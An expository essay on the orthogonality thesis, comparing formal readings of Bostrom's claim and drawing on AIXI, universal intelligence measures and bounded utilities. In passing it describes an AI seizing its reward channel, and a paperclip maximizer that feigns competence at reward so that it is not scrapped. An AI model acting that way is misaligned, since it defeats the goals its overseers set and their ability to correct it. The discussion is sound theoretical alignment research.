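# The orthogonality thesis: its formal statements and how strong each one is

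## What the thesis says and which parts of it can vary

The orthogonality thesis, in its usual form, holds that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an extremely intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, including ones that people would find pointless or monstrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording in 2012, in a paper on the motives of future artificial agents. Parts of the idea are much older. Bostrom points to David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire.

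Most of the interest in the thesis comes from the arguments that use it as a premise. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defends one such argument, as formulated by its critics Müller and Cannon. The argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals, and that superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity. The orthogonality thesis is the second premise. *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky's reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, bases two further claims on the thesis, that people could build a nice AI and that if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice anyway.

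Writers have used the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims of different strengths. A weak version is that some conceivable machine combines great intelligence with a worthless goal, and very little follows from this about the machines engineers will build. A stronger version is that intelligence is no evidence about goals. A lot follows from that claim, but it is much harder to defend. Other versions fall between these two.

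### Bostrom's sentence

Bostrom (2012) wrote in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He restated this as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" can "in principle" be combined with "more or less any final goal". According to the thesis, nearly every point on a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other corresponds to a possible agent.

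Bostrom's statement of the thesis uses the hedge "more or less any" twice. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take this as a sign that he was describing what we should typically expect to be possible, not an exceptionless law. Bostrom lists some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complex motives. Motives may only count as an agent's own if they connect properly with how the agent makes decisions, which takes processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

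In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis, taken literally, is false. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement (a true sentence that a given formal system cannot prove) of a more intelligent version of itself. Whenever the agent becomes more intelligent, the statement it has to prove changes. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

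The qualifier "in principle" is important. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects human beings. Earlier in the same paper, he remarks that an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may well be true, but it is a claim about difficulty, which is not part of the thesis as he words it. A reader who confuses the two claims will mistake the thesis for a prediction that AIs will have strange goals, rather than a claim that they could.

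The phrase "freely vary" can also mislead by suggesting that an agent's goal stays the same as its intelligence increases. Armstrong says explicitly that he is not defending a dynamic claim like this. He treats the thesis as a claim about which agents could exist, and leaves aside how an agent's intelligence or goals might change.

### Goals, and what an agent brings to them

The standard example in this literature is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. Making paperclips is its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake. It also wants steel, electricity and not to be switched off, but only because these lead to more paperclips, so these are instrumental goals. The thesis is about final goals only. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) stresses that instrumental goals will often coincide among agents whose final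 goals differ. So if a stamp-making machine and a paperclip-making machine both hoard steel, that is no evidence against orthogonality.

A final goal is usually formalized as a utility function, U, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximizer, U is the number of paperclips. Miller and colleagues rely on a standard result in economics, that a utility function can represent the preferences of any rational agent, and they treat this function as a full specification of what the agent cares about.

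Many agents have no such function written inside them. Armstrong mentions neural networks, evolved programs and humans, and for these he uses an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. The test is convenient but loose, because a contractor who makes paperclips only for pay will pass it for as long as the payments last, even though paperclips are not the contractor's final goal. To tell whether paperclips are an agent's final goal, we have to ask what it would do if the payments stopped, or look inside it.

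The other axis is intelligence. Armstrong proposes "efficiency" as a better word for it, because "intelligence" has too many connotations. An agent's efficiency is how well it achieves its goal with the resources it has, meaning its computing time, memory and materials. If two paperclip maximizers start with identical factories, identical computers and a tonne of wire each, and one makes 900,000 paperclips while the other makes 400,000, the first is more efficient. From here on, "intelligence" means efficiency unless another sense is named.

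Sophistication is how advanced an agent's design and knowledge are, apart from how much computing power it has. More hardware can make an agent perform better without making it more sophisticated. With enough hardware, a crude program that tries every option can beat a more refined planner. A claim about goals that holds for agents with enormous resources may not hold for sophisticated agents with modest ones, so it matters which quantity a writer means.

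Bostrom deliberately wrote "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers count good judgment about ends as part of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on whether it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and Parfit's man could have any level of that skill.

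Müller and Cannon think that this choice breaks the argument for existential risk. They say the premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, which covers every cognitive domain and so includes ethical reasoning, while the premise about goals concerns only instrumental intelligence. Häggström replies that he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, and that we may as well treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces clear counterexamples. The burden of proof does seem to lie with the critics. If instrumental intelligence is enough for a machine to outmanoeuvre its makers, both premises can use the word "intelligence" in that sense. Yudkowsky argues that defining intelligence to exclude paperclip maximizers would not change what they could do.

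### Why a level of intelligence needs a yardstick

The thesis refers to levels of intelligence, so there has to be a way to tell whether two agents with different goals are at the same level. Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that can accomplish any task at least as well as an average human, and his examples include composing ironic limericks and shopping for Halloween costumes. A paperclip maximizer will do neither if left alone, but it should not fail the test if it would write excellent limericks whenever doing so led to paperclips. "Can accomplish" therefore has to mean something like "would accomplish if it served the agent's own goal". Otherwise the test would measure motivation instead of ability, and agents with unusual goals would appear unintelligent.

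The best-known formal measure of machine intelligence runs into exactly this. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions by psychologists and distilled them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They then made it mathematical. An agent π and an environment μ take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. No environment may hand out more than 1 in total. Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The published formula is then

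Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and that respect the limit on rewards. K(μ) is the description length of the environment, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program for about a millionth.

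Some such weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data should be preferred. The resulting ranking seems sensible at the low end. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than one that acts at random, and higher than Deep Blue, which can only play chess. The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run. The scores cannot be computed exactly because K is uncomputable.

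The weighting has drawn criticism. K depends on a reference machine, roughly the programming language in which the shortest program is written. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine hardly matters because switching adds at most a constant number of bits, but a constant in the exponent can change the weights a great deal. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, observe that if one picked a machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs, the measure would amount to a test of chess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

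The more serious difficulty for orthogonality, though, is that the formula scores every agent by the reward it receives. Legg and Hutter themselves say that the agent's goal is "in a sense" fixed, and that flexibility comes from different environments rewarding different things. This is a reasonable design for a test, but it makes goals vary with the environment instead of the agent, which removes the final-goal axis from Bostrom's two.

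A toy case shows the effect. Take two environments of equal weight. In one of them the action "left" earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, while "right" earns nothing. In the other, "right" pays and "left" doesn't. Put four agents through both:

| Agent | Total where "left" pays | Total where "right" pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward: tries left, then keeps to whatever pays | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
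| Tosses a fair coin every round | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always goes left, because the paperclips are there | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Avoids reward: tries left, then keeps to whatever does not pay | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The paperclip maximizer would get the same score as the coin even if it understood both environments perfectly and had a flawless plan for getting paperclips out of them.

Alexander and Hutter prove a general version. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, so environments can punish as well as reward. For each agent π they define a dual π′, which acts as π would if every reward it received had the opposite sign. For each environment μ they define a dual μ′, which flips the sign of every reward. Replacing both agent and environment with their duals flips the sign of the total reward, so V(π′, μ′) = −V(π, μ). If the reference machine is symmetric, meaning that μ and μ′ always have the same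 description length and therefore the same weight, then summing over all environments gives Υ(π′) = −Υ(π). An agent whose actions do not depend on rewards behaves exactly like its dual, so Υ(π) = −Υ(π) and its score must be zero.

So on a symmetric machine, a brilliant agent that ignores reward gets exactly the same score as one that repeats a single action forever. The proof needs the symmetry, because on other machines an easily described environment that gives every agent full reward can dominate the sum and make every agent's score positive. The result also covers only agents that ignore reward entirely. A paperclip maximizer that realised its makers would scrap it for a low score might pursue reward very competently so that it could keep making paperclips, and it would then score well.

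Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one, because inverting the rewards turns an agent that minimizes reward into one that maximizes it, and vice versa. Alexander and Hutter raise the possibility of taking the absolute value of the score, just as someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-or-false test must have known the right ones. They say this would fit Bostrom's thesis more closely. That is true for agents that try to minimize reward, but it doesn't help with the paperclip maximizer, whose score of zero would stay zero.

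A better repair is to score each agent by its own goal. Legg and Hutter come close to this when they grant that a "more accurate framework" would have a separate goal system to interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly, though they treat it as part of the environment for convenience. Their remark could be formalised by replacing V(π, μ) with V(π, μ, U), the utility that π can expect in μ as measured by its own U, though they don't give this formula themselves. But the scores would then not be comparable between agents. An agent whose U assigns the maximum to every outcome would get a perfect score for doing nothing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives this as the reason the measure covers only agents whose utility is reward from the environment, since it would otherwise favour agents that simply have high utility values.

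It would overcorrect for that problem to divide an agent's result on U by the best result that any agent with the same resources could get. For every goal, some agent gets the best result or comes arbitrarily close to it, so every goal would have an agent at or near the top level, and the thesis would be true by definition. A useful measure has to count how well an agent achieves its own goal and still mean the same thing for paperclips as for stamps. No one seems to have published a measure that clearly does both. The workable substitute is the earlier conditional test, which measures how well the agent would do each task on a list if doing it served its goal. Even this test will not always give a single number. Häggström treats intelligence as having many dimensions and counts one agent as more intelligent than another only if it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none, which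 leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

### A template

With those reservations, Bostrom's sentence has a simple logical shape. He gives no formula; a rendering of his words would be

∀U ∈ G, ∀n, ∃π ∈ A: π has goal U and π reaches level n.

The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is", so the formula means that for every goal U in the class G and every level n, there is an agent π in the class A that has goal U and reaches level n.

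A claim of this shape is false if there is even one goal and one level that no agent in A combines. Showing this requires ruling out every agent in A, which nobody can do by examining machines one at a time. This is probably why opponents of the thesis tend to give general reasons, such as that any sufficiently intelligent being would recognise and obey moral truths, while its defenders describe particular agents.

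The phrase "reaches level n" raises a small problem at low levels of intelligence. Armstrong omits the lower levels from his version, arguing that one can always make an agent stupider. But Bostrom's remark about memory suggests that an agent that has lost enough capacity may no longer be able to hold a sufficiently complex goal. This matters little, because nearly all the disputes are about very intelligent agents.

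Almost everything else in the template can change, including which goals are in G. Armstrong's exclusions are described above. Yudkowsky instead limits G to tractable goals, those for which good actions can be found with feasible computation. This excludes making a certain digital fingerprint of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible, since no one could work out how to do it. It also excludes having a number of apples on a table that is both even and odd. Armstrong allows logically impossible goals, because he says an agent can perfectly well try to disprove a basic law of logic. They disagree less than it appears, because Armstrong is asking whether an agent can have a goal, while Yudkowsky is asking how well the agent can pursue it, and there is no way to do well at an impossible goal.

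The class A may include every logically possible agent, only those that physics allows, or only those that people could build. It also matters whether the claim is about some agent in A or all of them. Yudkowsky insists that it is about "at least one". The thesis does not require that every design can take every goal, and some designs can only care about their own sensory input.

The template doesn't specify the environment. What is possible for a paperclip maximizer alone in the universe may not be possible for one among powerful rivals who can inspect its goals. The template also doesn't limit the computing power or design effort that an agent with goal U at level n might need, but one can add a clause that does. One can also weaken "every n" to a claim about the limit, as intelligence or resources grow without bound.

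Finally, the template is a claim about possibility, but many readers take it as a claim about probability. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this confusion to the name. It says Bostrom's arguments aim to establish the very weak thesis that neither logic nor physics rules out more than a few pairings of intelligence and motivation, but the word "orthogonality" encourages people to think of statistical independence. The possibility claim doesn't imply independence. Every point on Bostrom's graph could have an agent on it even if 99% of the agents ever built clustered along one narrow band. You could then still infer a good deal about what a machine wants from how intelligent it is.

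### What makes one version stronger than another

One claim is stronger than another if it entails the other and the other does not entail it. Proving the stronger claim therefore also proves the weaker one, and refuting the weaker claim also refutes the stronger one. Strength in this sense is not a measure of how good the evidence is. A stronger claim is usually harder to support, because there are more ways for it to be false.

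The order of "for every" and "there is" affects how strong the thesis is. In a world with two goals, paperclips and stamps, and two machines, each wired to make one of them, it is true that for every goal there is a machine that pursues it, but false that there is a machine that will pursue whichever goal you enter. Adding a machine with a dial for choosing the goal makes both statements true. The second statement is stronger because it implies the first, while the two single-purpose machines show that the first can be true without the second.

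The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters for claims about how much extra computing power odd goals require. Suppose that agents need more of it the odder their goals are: one extra unit for the first goal on an endless list, two for the second, and so on. Then for every goal there is a finite amount that is enough, but there is no finite amount that is enough for every goal. Two people could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether "odd goals need only a finite amount of extra computing power", because one means that each goal has its own finite amount and the other means that a single amount is enough for all of them.

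Changing the classes G and A can also change the thesis's strength. Adding goals to G makes the claim stronger or leaves its strength unchanged, because it must then hold for more goals. If A is expanded instead, the claim becomes weaker or stays the same, because more agents could satisfy it. When both classes change at once, there may be no ranking. For example, "some logically possible agent exists for every goal" and "people could build an agent for every simple goal" do not entail each other, so neither is stronger.

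Writers on the thesis already use "strong" as a label, but they mean different things by it. In Yudkowsky's strong form, wanting a goal adds no difficulty to achieving it. Miller and colleagues call the thesis strong when it has to hold in any given environment, and weak when it has to hold in at least one. Armstrong uses "strong Orthogonality thesis" for the claim that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, in contrast to a fallback claim that high intelligence constrains goals very little. Armstrong's strong thesis is therefore close to Yudkowsky's weak one. Neither Yudkowsky's strong form nor that of Miller and colleagues entails the other, because Yudkowsky's does not settle what happens in every environment, and theirs may put no limit on the difficulty that wanting a goal adds.

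Names that describe the content are safer.

| Name | Claim | What happens to the template |
|---|---|---|
| Existence reading | For every admissible goal and every level of intelligence, some possible agent combines them | A takes in all possible agents |
| Buildability reading | If we can build agents of a given level at all, we can build them with almost any goal | A shrinks to agents that people could make |
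| No-extra-cost reading | An agent that wants U for itself needs no more than the search for high-U actions already needs | A cap on cost comes in |
| Asymptotic reading | A claim about goals or costs need hold only as intelligence or resources grow without limit | A limit replaces "every n" |
| Goal-preservation reading | An agent can become more intelligent while keeping the goal it has | One agent at two times replaces a single snapshot |
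| Statistical reading | Learning how intelligent an agent is tells us little or nothing about its goals | A probability replaces "there is" |

Goal preservation and the statistical reading depart furthest from the template. Goal preservation requires a single agent to have the same goal U at level n and at some higher level m. Finding two different agents with goal U, one at each level, is not enough. The statistical reading requires a distribution of how common each kind of agent is, which Bostrom's graph does not contain. Its claim is roughly P(goal is U | level is n) ≈ P(goal is U), and whether this is true can depend on whether the distribution covers, say, all possible programs or the systems that companies are likely to train.

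## The existence reading: some possible agent for every goal

The existence reading lets the class A include every logically possible agent, however impractical. The template for Bostrom's sentence then becomes

∀U ∈ G, ∀n, ∃π: π has goal U and π reaches level n,

where π can be any agent that one can describe without contradiction. To prove this, a defender needs a construction, a recipe that turns any goal in G into an agent with that goal and the required intelligence. As before, a single impossible pairing would refute it.

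Describing one paperclip maximizer proves the claim only for paperclips. Counting possible minds doesn't prove it for every goal either. Yudkowsky observes that if a mind takes a million bits to specify, there are 2^1,000,000 candidates, and only one needs property P for such a mind to be possible. But the number of candidates is irrelevant if P is impossible. For example, none of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits contains both an even and an odd number of ones. Yudkowsky concedes that the same argument would support minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, and that a sceptic could take it to support only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. Constructing the agent avoids this problem because it shows how the agent works.

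### One agent per goal, or one design for all goals

The plain version of the claim requires some possible agent for each goal, but the design can differ from goal to goal. The uniform version requires one design that accepts any goal. Formally, there is a program D such that, for every U in G and every level n, D becomes an agent with goal U at level n when given U and n. D has to be finite. Otherwise an infinite list that pairs each goal with its own agent would count as a design, and the two versions would be equivalent.

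An example from computability theory shows that the plain version can be true while the uniform one is false. Number all computer programs, and for each number k consider the goal of printing the correct answer to the question "does program k ever stop?" For each k, some program achieves the goal, because one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of them is right. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program gives the right answer for every k. (Neither of the two programs understands anything about the question, which is a warning about what success alone can show.)

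The existence reading requires only that some agent be possible for each goal, and the design can differ from goal to goal. In practice, though, the constructions people offer use a single design with a slot for the goal, and only the contents of the slot change. Yudkowsky explicitly says he is not making the even stronger claim that every design must suit every goal.

### How AIXI works

AIXI is the usual starting point. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 as an ideal agent for problems in which an environment hands out rewards. It works like this:

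1. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward.
2. It treats every computable environment ν as a hypothesis about the world, with a starting weight of 2^(−K(ν)), as in Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure.
3. After each percept, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that percept, and rescales the weights.
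4. For every policy, meaning a rule that picks an action after every possible history, it calculates the total reward to expect, averaged over the hypotheses by weight. Later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.
5. It takes the next action of the best policy, then starts again.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The first, that the left lever gives a reward, takes 10 bits to describe. The second, that the right lever does, takes 12 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the agent gives the first hypothesis a probability of 80% and pulls the left lever. If it gets no reward, the probability of the first hypothesis drops to zero and the agent pulls the right lever from then on. AIXI does this with infinitely many hypotheses, which is why no computer can run it.

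*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that it gets the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, though not the highest reward in every environment. The starting weights determine how much each environment counts in the average.

Armstrong uses AIXI to argue for the existence reading. He says that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal that is triggered when the goal is met, and that AIXI is the best possible maximizer of whatever signal it receives. He concludes that there is a supremely intelligent agent for every measurable goal. The argument has two weak points.

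The first is the word "best". In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show how much it depends on the starting weights. For any computable policy, such as never moving, we can put most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An agent with these weights stays still because it expects to lose all future reward if it moves. It never learns otherwise, because everything it perceives while staying still fits that hypothesis perfectly. It moves only if it already expects almost no reward from staying still. Such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with a different set of weights.

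AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only relative to a choice of weights, and nobody has found a clearly correct choice. This is a bigger problem for AIXI as a standard of intelligence than for orthogonality. The existence reading requires an intelligent agent for each goal, and bad weights can make an agent perform badly just as easily when its reward is for chess as when it is for paperclips.

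The second, more damaging weak point is that an agent that makes paperclips because they bring reward has reward as its final goal. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes a reward of +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. An AIXI agent rewarded this way plays good chess as long as winning is the surest way to get the +1. If it could seize the reward channel and send itself the +1 directly, it would have no reason to keep playing. Armstrong's pairing shows that, for any measurable goal, some intelligent agent will serve it under the right reward scheme, but not that an intelligent agent can have any goal as its final goal.

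### Putting the goal into the formula

The obvious repair is to take the reward out and put U in its place. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, do this rigorously. Write ξ for the weighted mixture of all the environments, and V(π, ξ, U) for the utility that policy π can expect in that mixture. Their published definition, in slightly simplified notation, is

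π* = argmax_π V(π, ξ, U),

where "argmax" picks out the policy with the highest value. Here U is a function of the whole history of actions and percepts, and percepts need not include a reward at all. This allows more goals than a sum of rewards does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that anyone who writes a goal as a standard reward function forces it to obey five axioms, which may not suit every purpose.

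Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for every continuous U. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough opening stretch of a history fixes its utility as closely as one likes. Without it, there may be no best policy, as their example shows. An agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth nothing. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and at step 100 it is worth 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

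This is a goal with no agent only if the top level of intelligence requires the best possible result. An agent that presses at step 1,000 scores 0.999, and for any score below 1, some agent scores higher. The example therefore counts against the claim that every goal has an optimal agent, but not against the weaker claim that every goal has an agent as good as you like.

Goals without an upper limit cause a worse problem. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to a world with 2 paperclips, 1/4 to a world with 4, 1/8 to one with 8, and so on. Each world adds 1 to the expected number, so the total is infinite and the agent can't use it to compare policies. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that for AIXI-like agents, if U is a computable function of perceptions and has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined.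 Among all computable environments, some yield utilities that grow faster than any computable function, while the agent's probabilities have a computable lower bound, so infinitely many environments contribute at least 1 each.

A plain count of perceived paperclips is a goal of this kind. De Blanc's simplest remedy is to bound the utility function. For instance, c paperclips could have a utility of c/(c + 1), which never exceeds 1. The agent still prefers more paperclips, but its attitude to risk changes, so it has a different goal. Offered either 10 paperclips for certain or a fair coin toss for 1,000 or none, an agent that counts paperclips takes the toss, because it expects 500 on average. The bounded agent values the certain 10 at about 0.91 and the toss at about 0.5, so it takes the 10.

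Even the bounded version doesn't meet Wyeth and Hutter's condition if the future is endless, because a history with no paperclips so far might still end up with millions. The agent would also have to discount later paperclips or stop counting at a fixed date. So their theorem covers a paperclip maximizer with these limits, but not the unlimited one of the standard story. De Blanc's result doesn't rule out the unlimited one altogether, because an agent that considers fewer environments, or is certain that the universe has a finite amount of metal, can have a finite expected utility for every policy.

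### What AIXI cannot want

For all these agents, U depends only on the history of actions and percepts, so it cannot equal the actual number of paperclips in the world. For example, one world might contain a factory that makes a million paperclips, while another contains no paperclips, only a screen that shows the agent the same factory in perfect detail. If the agent's actions and percepts are the same in both worlds, U must have the same value in both, even though the number of paperclips differs.

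De Blanc compares this to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of their families, and calls it perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper. Yudkowsky says that reworking AIXI so that its goal is to make diamonds would not be easy. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict percepts, and each can represent the world differently. One might contain atoms and another a table of pixels. Neither program specifies which parts are diamonds, so a goal about diamonds has nothing to refer to.

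The way out is to give the agent a model that does describe the world in the terms its goal uses. Yudkowsky mentions unbounded formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and optimize any given goal. He doesn't write one out on his page, but a rendering of the idea is

π* = argmax_π Σ P(w | π) · U(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and P(w | π) is the probability of world w if the agent follows policy π. The formula asks how many paperclips each policy would lead to and picks the policy with the most. Armstrong's other ideal agent has this form. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that understands the laws of physics, calculates the future, and advises an obedient agent inside.

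If the sets of policies and worlds are both finite, the formula always has an answer, whatever numbers U assigns. If the model is also accurate, no other policy can be expected to do better by U. The agent would also write excellent limericks if limericks led to paperclips, so it passes the conditional test of intelligence. Changing only U would produce a stamp maximizer instead. This construction is the strongest support for the existence reading, and it also supports the uniform version.

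This construction requires someone to supply the accurate model and more computing power than the environment itself contains. This requirement doesn't matter for the existence reading. Armstrong argues separately that such agents could exist in the real world, and AIXItl, a cut-down version of AIXI, is computable, but those arguments belong to other readings. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the simplest formulas also leave out agents that can rewrite themselves.

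### Does every goal have an agent trivially?

The existence reading may be too easy to satisfy. There is an elementary argument for it that comes from none of these works. If programs are limited to 1,000 bits of code and a billion steps of computation, there are fewer than 2^1,001 of them. When all of them are placed in the same environment, at least one has the highest expected score under U, because a finite list of numbers always has a largest. This is true whatever U is, so every goal has a program that serves it as well as any program within those limits can.

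The argument is valid, but it proves much less than the thesis claims. Suppose the goal is to open a safe with a 20-digit code. A program that happens to contain the right 20 digits gets a perfect score, but it has no intelligence and would be useless with any other safe. Suppose instead that the programs have to open a million safes with different codes, each in a room that contains clues. A program of 1,000 bits can't store a million codes, so it has to use the clues to do well. Some program still scores highest, but the argument doesn't establish whether it opens 97% of the safes or 3%. The existence reading has content only if the best program scores high across many environments.

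It also requires the winner to have U as its goal. A program that opens safes because it wants to see what is inside might beat every program that wants them open. Armstrong's informal test, whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, would not distinguish the two. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, whether a system is a goal-directed agent depends on how well beliefs and desires describe its behaviour, and there is no observer-independent fact about it. Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a method for estimating the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, but tested it only in small grid worlds. The method would presumably classify the program with the memorized code as a device, because "prints these 20 digits" describes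 its behaviour completely.

Without some such restriction, we can assign a goal to anything, even a brick. If U is 1 when the brick does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, the brick maximizes U perfectly. We can also fit beliefs to behavior. Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for any policy, some prior makes that policy the only optimal one. If we may choose goals and beliefs freely to fit what a system has already done, we can describe any system as pursuing a goal with great skill. To be worth discussing, a goal has to be about outcomes, and it has to let us predict what the system would do in circumstances we haven't yet observed.

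The formula with a world model meets both demands because it uses U to choose its actions. If you change U, its behavior changes in a way you can predict. This makes it a better argument for the existence reading than the observation that some program always wins.

### Which goals have to go

An agent can have and work on Armstrong's goal of proving the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, even though it can't achieve it, so the goal is a weaker counterexample to the existence reading than it seems. Let F5 be the formal system that contains everything an agent at intelligence level 5 can prove, F6 the same for level 6, and so on, with each system containing the one below it. The agent at level 5 can't prove the Gödel statement of F6, because F6 can't prove its own Gödel statement (if it is consistent) and F5 proves nothing that F6 doesn't. The agent at level 6 can't prove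 the Gödel statement of F7 for the same reason.

The two agents have different utility functions because they are trying to prove different sentences. Armstrong is right that such a goal is incompatible with changes in intelligence. But the existence reading is about which agents are possible, not about changes, and an agent with this kind of goal can exist at every level. If the goal is instead to prove one fixed sentence, such as the Gödel statement of F6, agents at every level can have that goal, and some of the higher ones could achieve it.

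The wish to be much less efficient is similar. Armstrong grants that an agent with this wish could start at any level of intelligence, but objects that it wouldn't stay there long and that it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. Those are good reasons to think we will never meet such an agent, but they don't rule out one existing briefly. A very intelligent agent with this wish would be very good at making itself less efficient.

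Yudkowsky gives a better example: "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips." No agent, however intelligent, can have making paperclips as its final goal and also fit that description. The conflict arises because the goal specifies the agent's reasons as well as the result. If G contains only functions that score outcomes in the world, it excludes such goals.

Some goals are too complex to store in practice. If the world is described by 300 yes-or-no features, there are 2^300 possible outcomes, or about 2 × 10^90. A goal that classifies each outcome as good or bad, with no pattern, takes one bit per outcome to write down, which is far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A logically possible agent can have any amount of memory, so strictly speaking the existence reading can include this goal. Armstrong excludes it because he also wants his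 thesis to hold for agents that could function on a reasonable scale.

Another exception holds even if agents can have any finite amount of memory. Each program is a finite string, so one can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, then even among goals that rate each outcome 0 or 1, some have no program. One can construct such a goal by giving outcome 1 the opposite of the rating that program 1's goal gives it, outcome 2 the opposite of program 2's rating, and so on. The new goal differs from every program's goal on at least one outcome, so no program has it. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, and it implies that nearly all such goals have no program. If agents are programs and G contains every mathematical function, the existence reading is therefore false.

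A defender can reply that agents need not be programs. AIXI isn't one, and by Wyeth and Hutter's theorem every continuous U has a best policy, even if no computer could calculate U. A defender can also keep to programs and accept a close match to the goal. If U is continuous, then after some number of steps nothing later in the history can change its value by as much as 0.01. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are finitely many histories of that length, so a finite table can list the value of each to within 0.01. A program can store the table, and a policy that is optimal according to the table scores at most 0.02 below the best policy for U. The same argument works for any margin, so for every continuous goal there is a program whose goal is as close to it as one wants.

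All this affects what "more or less any final goal" can mean.

| Meaning of "more or less any goal" | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| Every function that scores outcomes | False if agents are programs and outcomes are infinite in number |
| Every goal that some program can compute | Survives the diagonal argument, but complex goals need agents with large memories |
| Every continuous function of the agent's history | Wyeth and Hutter prove that each has an optimal policy, though it may be uncomputable |
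| Every goal that a program of at most b bits can compute | Weaker, and suited to agents with limited memory |
| Most goals | Has no definite meaning until someone says how to count goals |

"Most goals" is the least clear reading of the phrase, though it sounds natural, because what counts as "most" depends on how goals are weighted. If all descriptions of up to 1,000 bits count equally, about 99.9% of them are longer than 990 bits, so an agent with room for only 990 bits can store hardly any. If the descriptions of each length L instead share a total weight of 2^(−L), those longer than 990 bits together weigh less than 2^(−990), and the same agent can store practically all of them by weight.

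Bostrom's other hedge, "more or less any level", raises fewer problems. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano notes that the phrase could exclude the highest levels, though he thinks Bostrom meant to exclude only low ones. If the highest level requires an optimal policy, the button that is always worth pressing later does provide an exception.

### Does intelligence include moral insight?

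Most opponents of the thesis object because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would see that paperclips are not worth making, not because of Gödel statements. Armstrong's example is A. Kornai, who relies on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If this is true of every possible agent, the existence reading is false for paperclips and most other goals.

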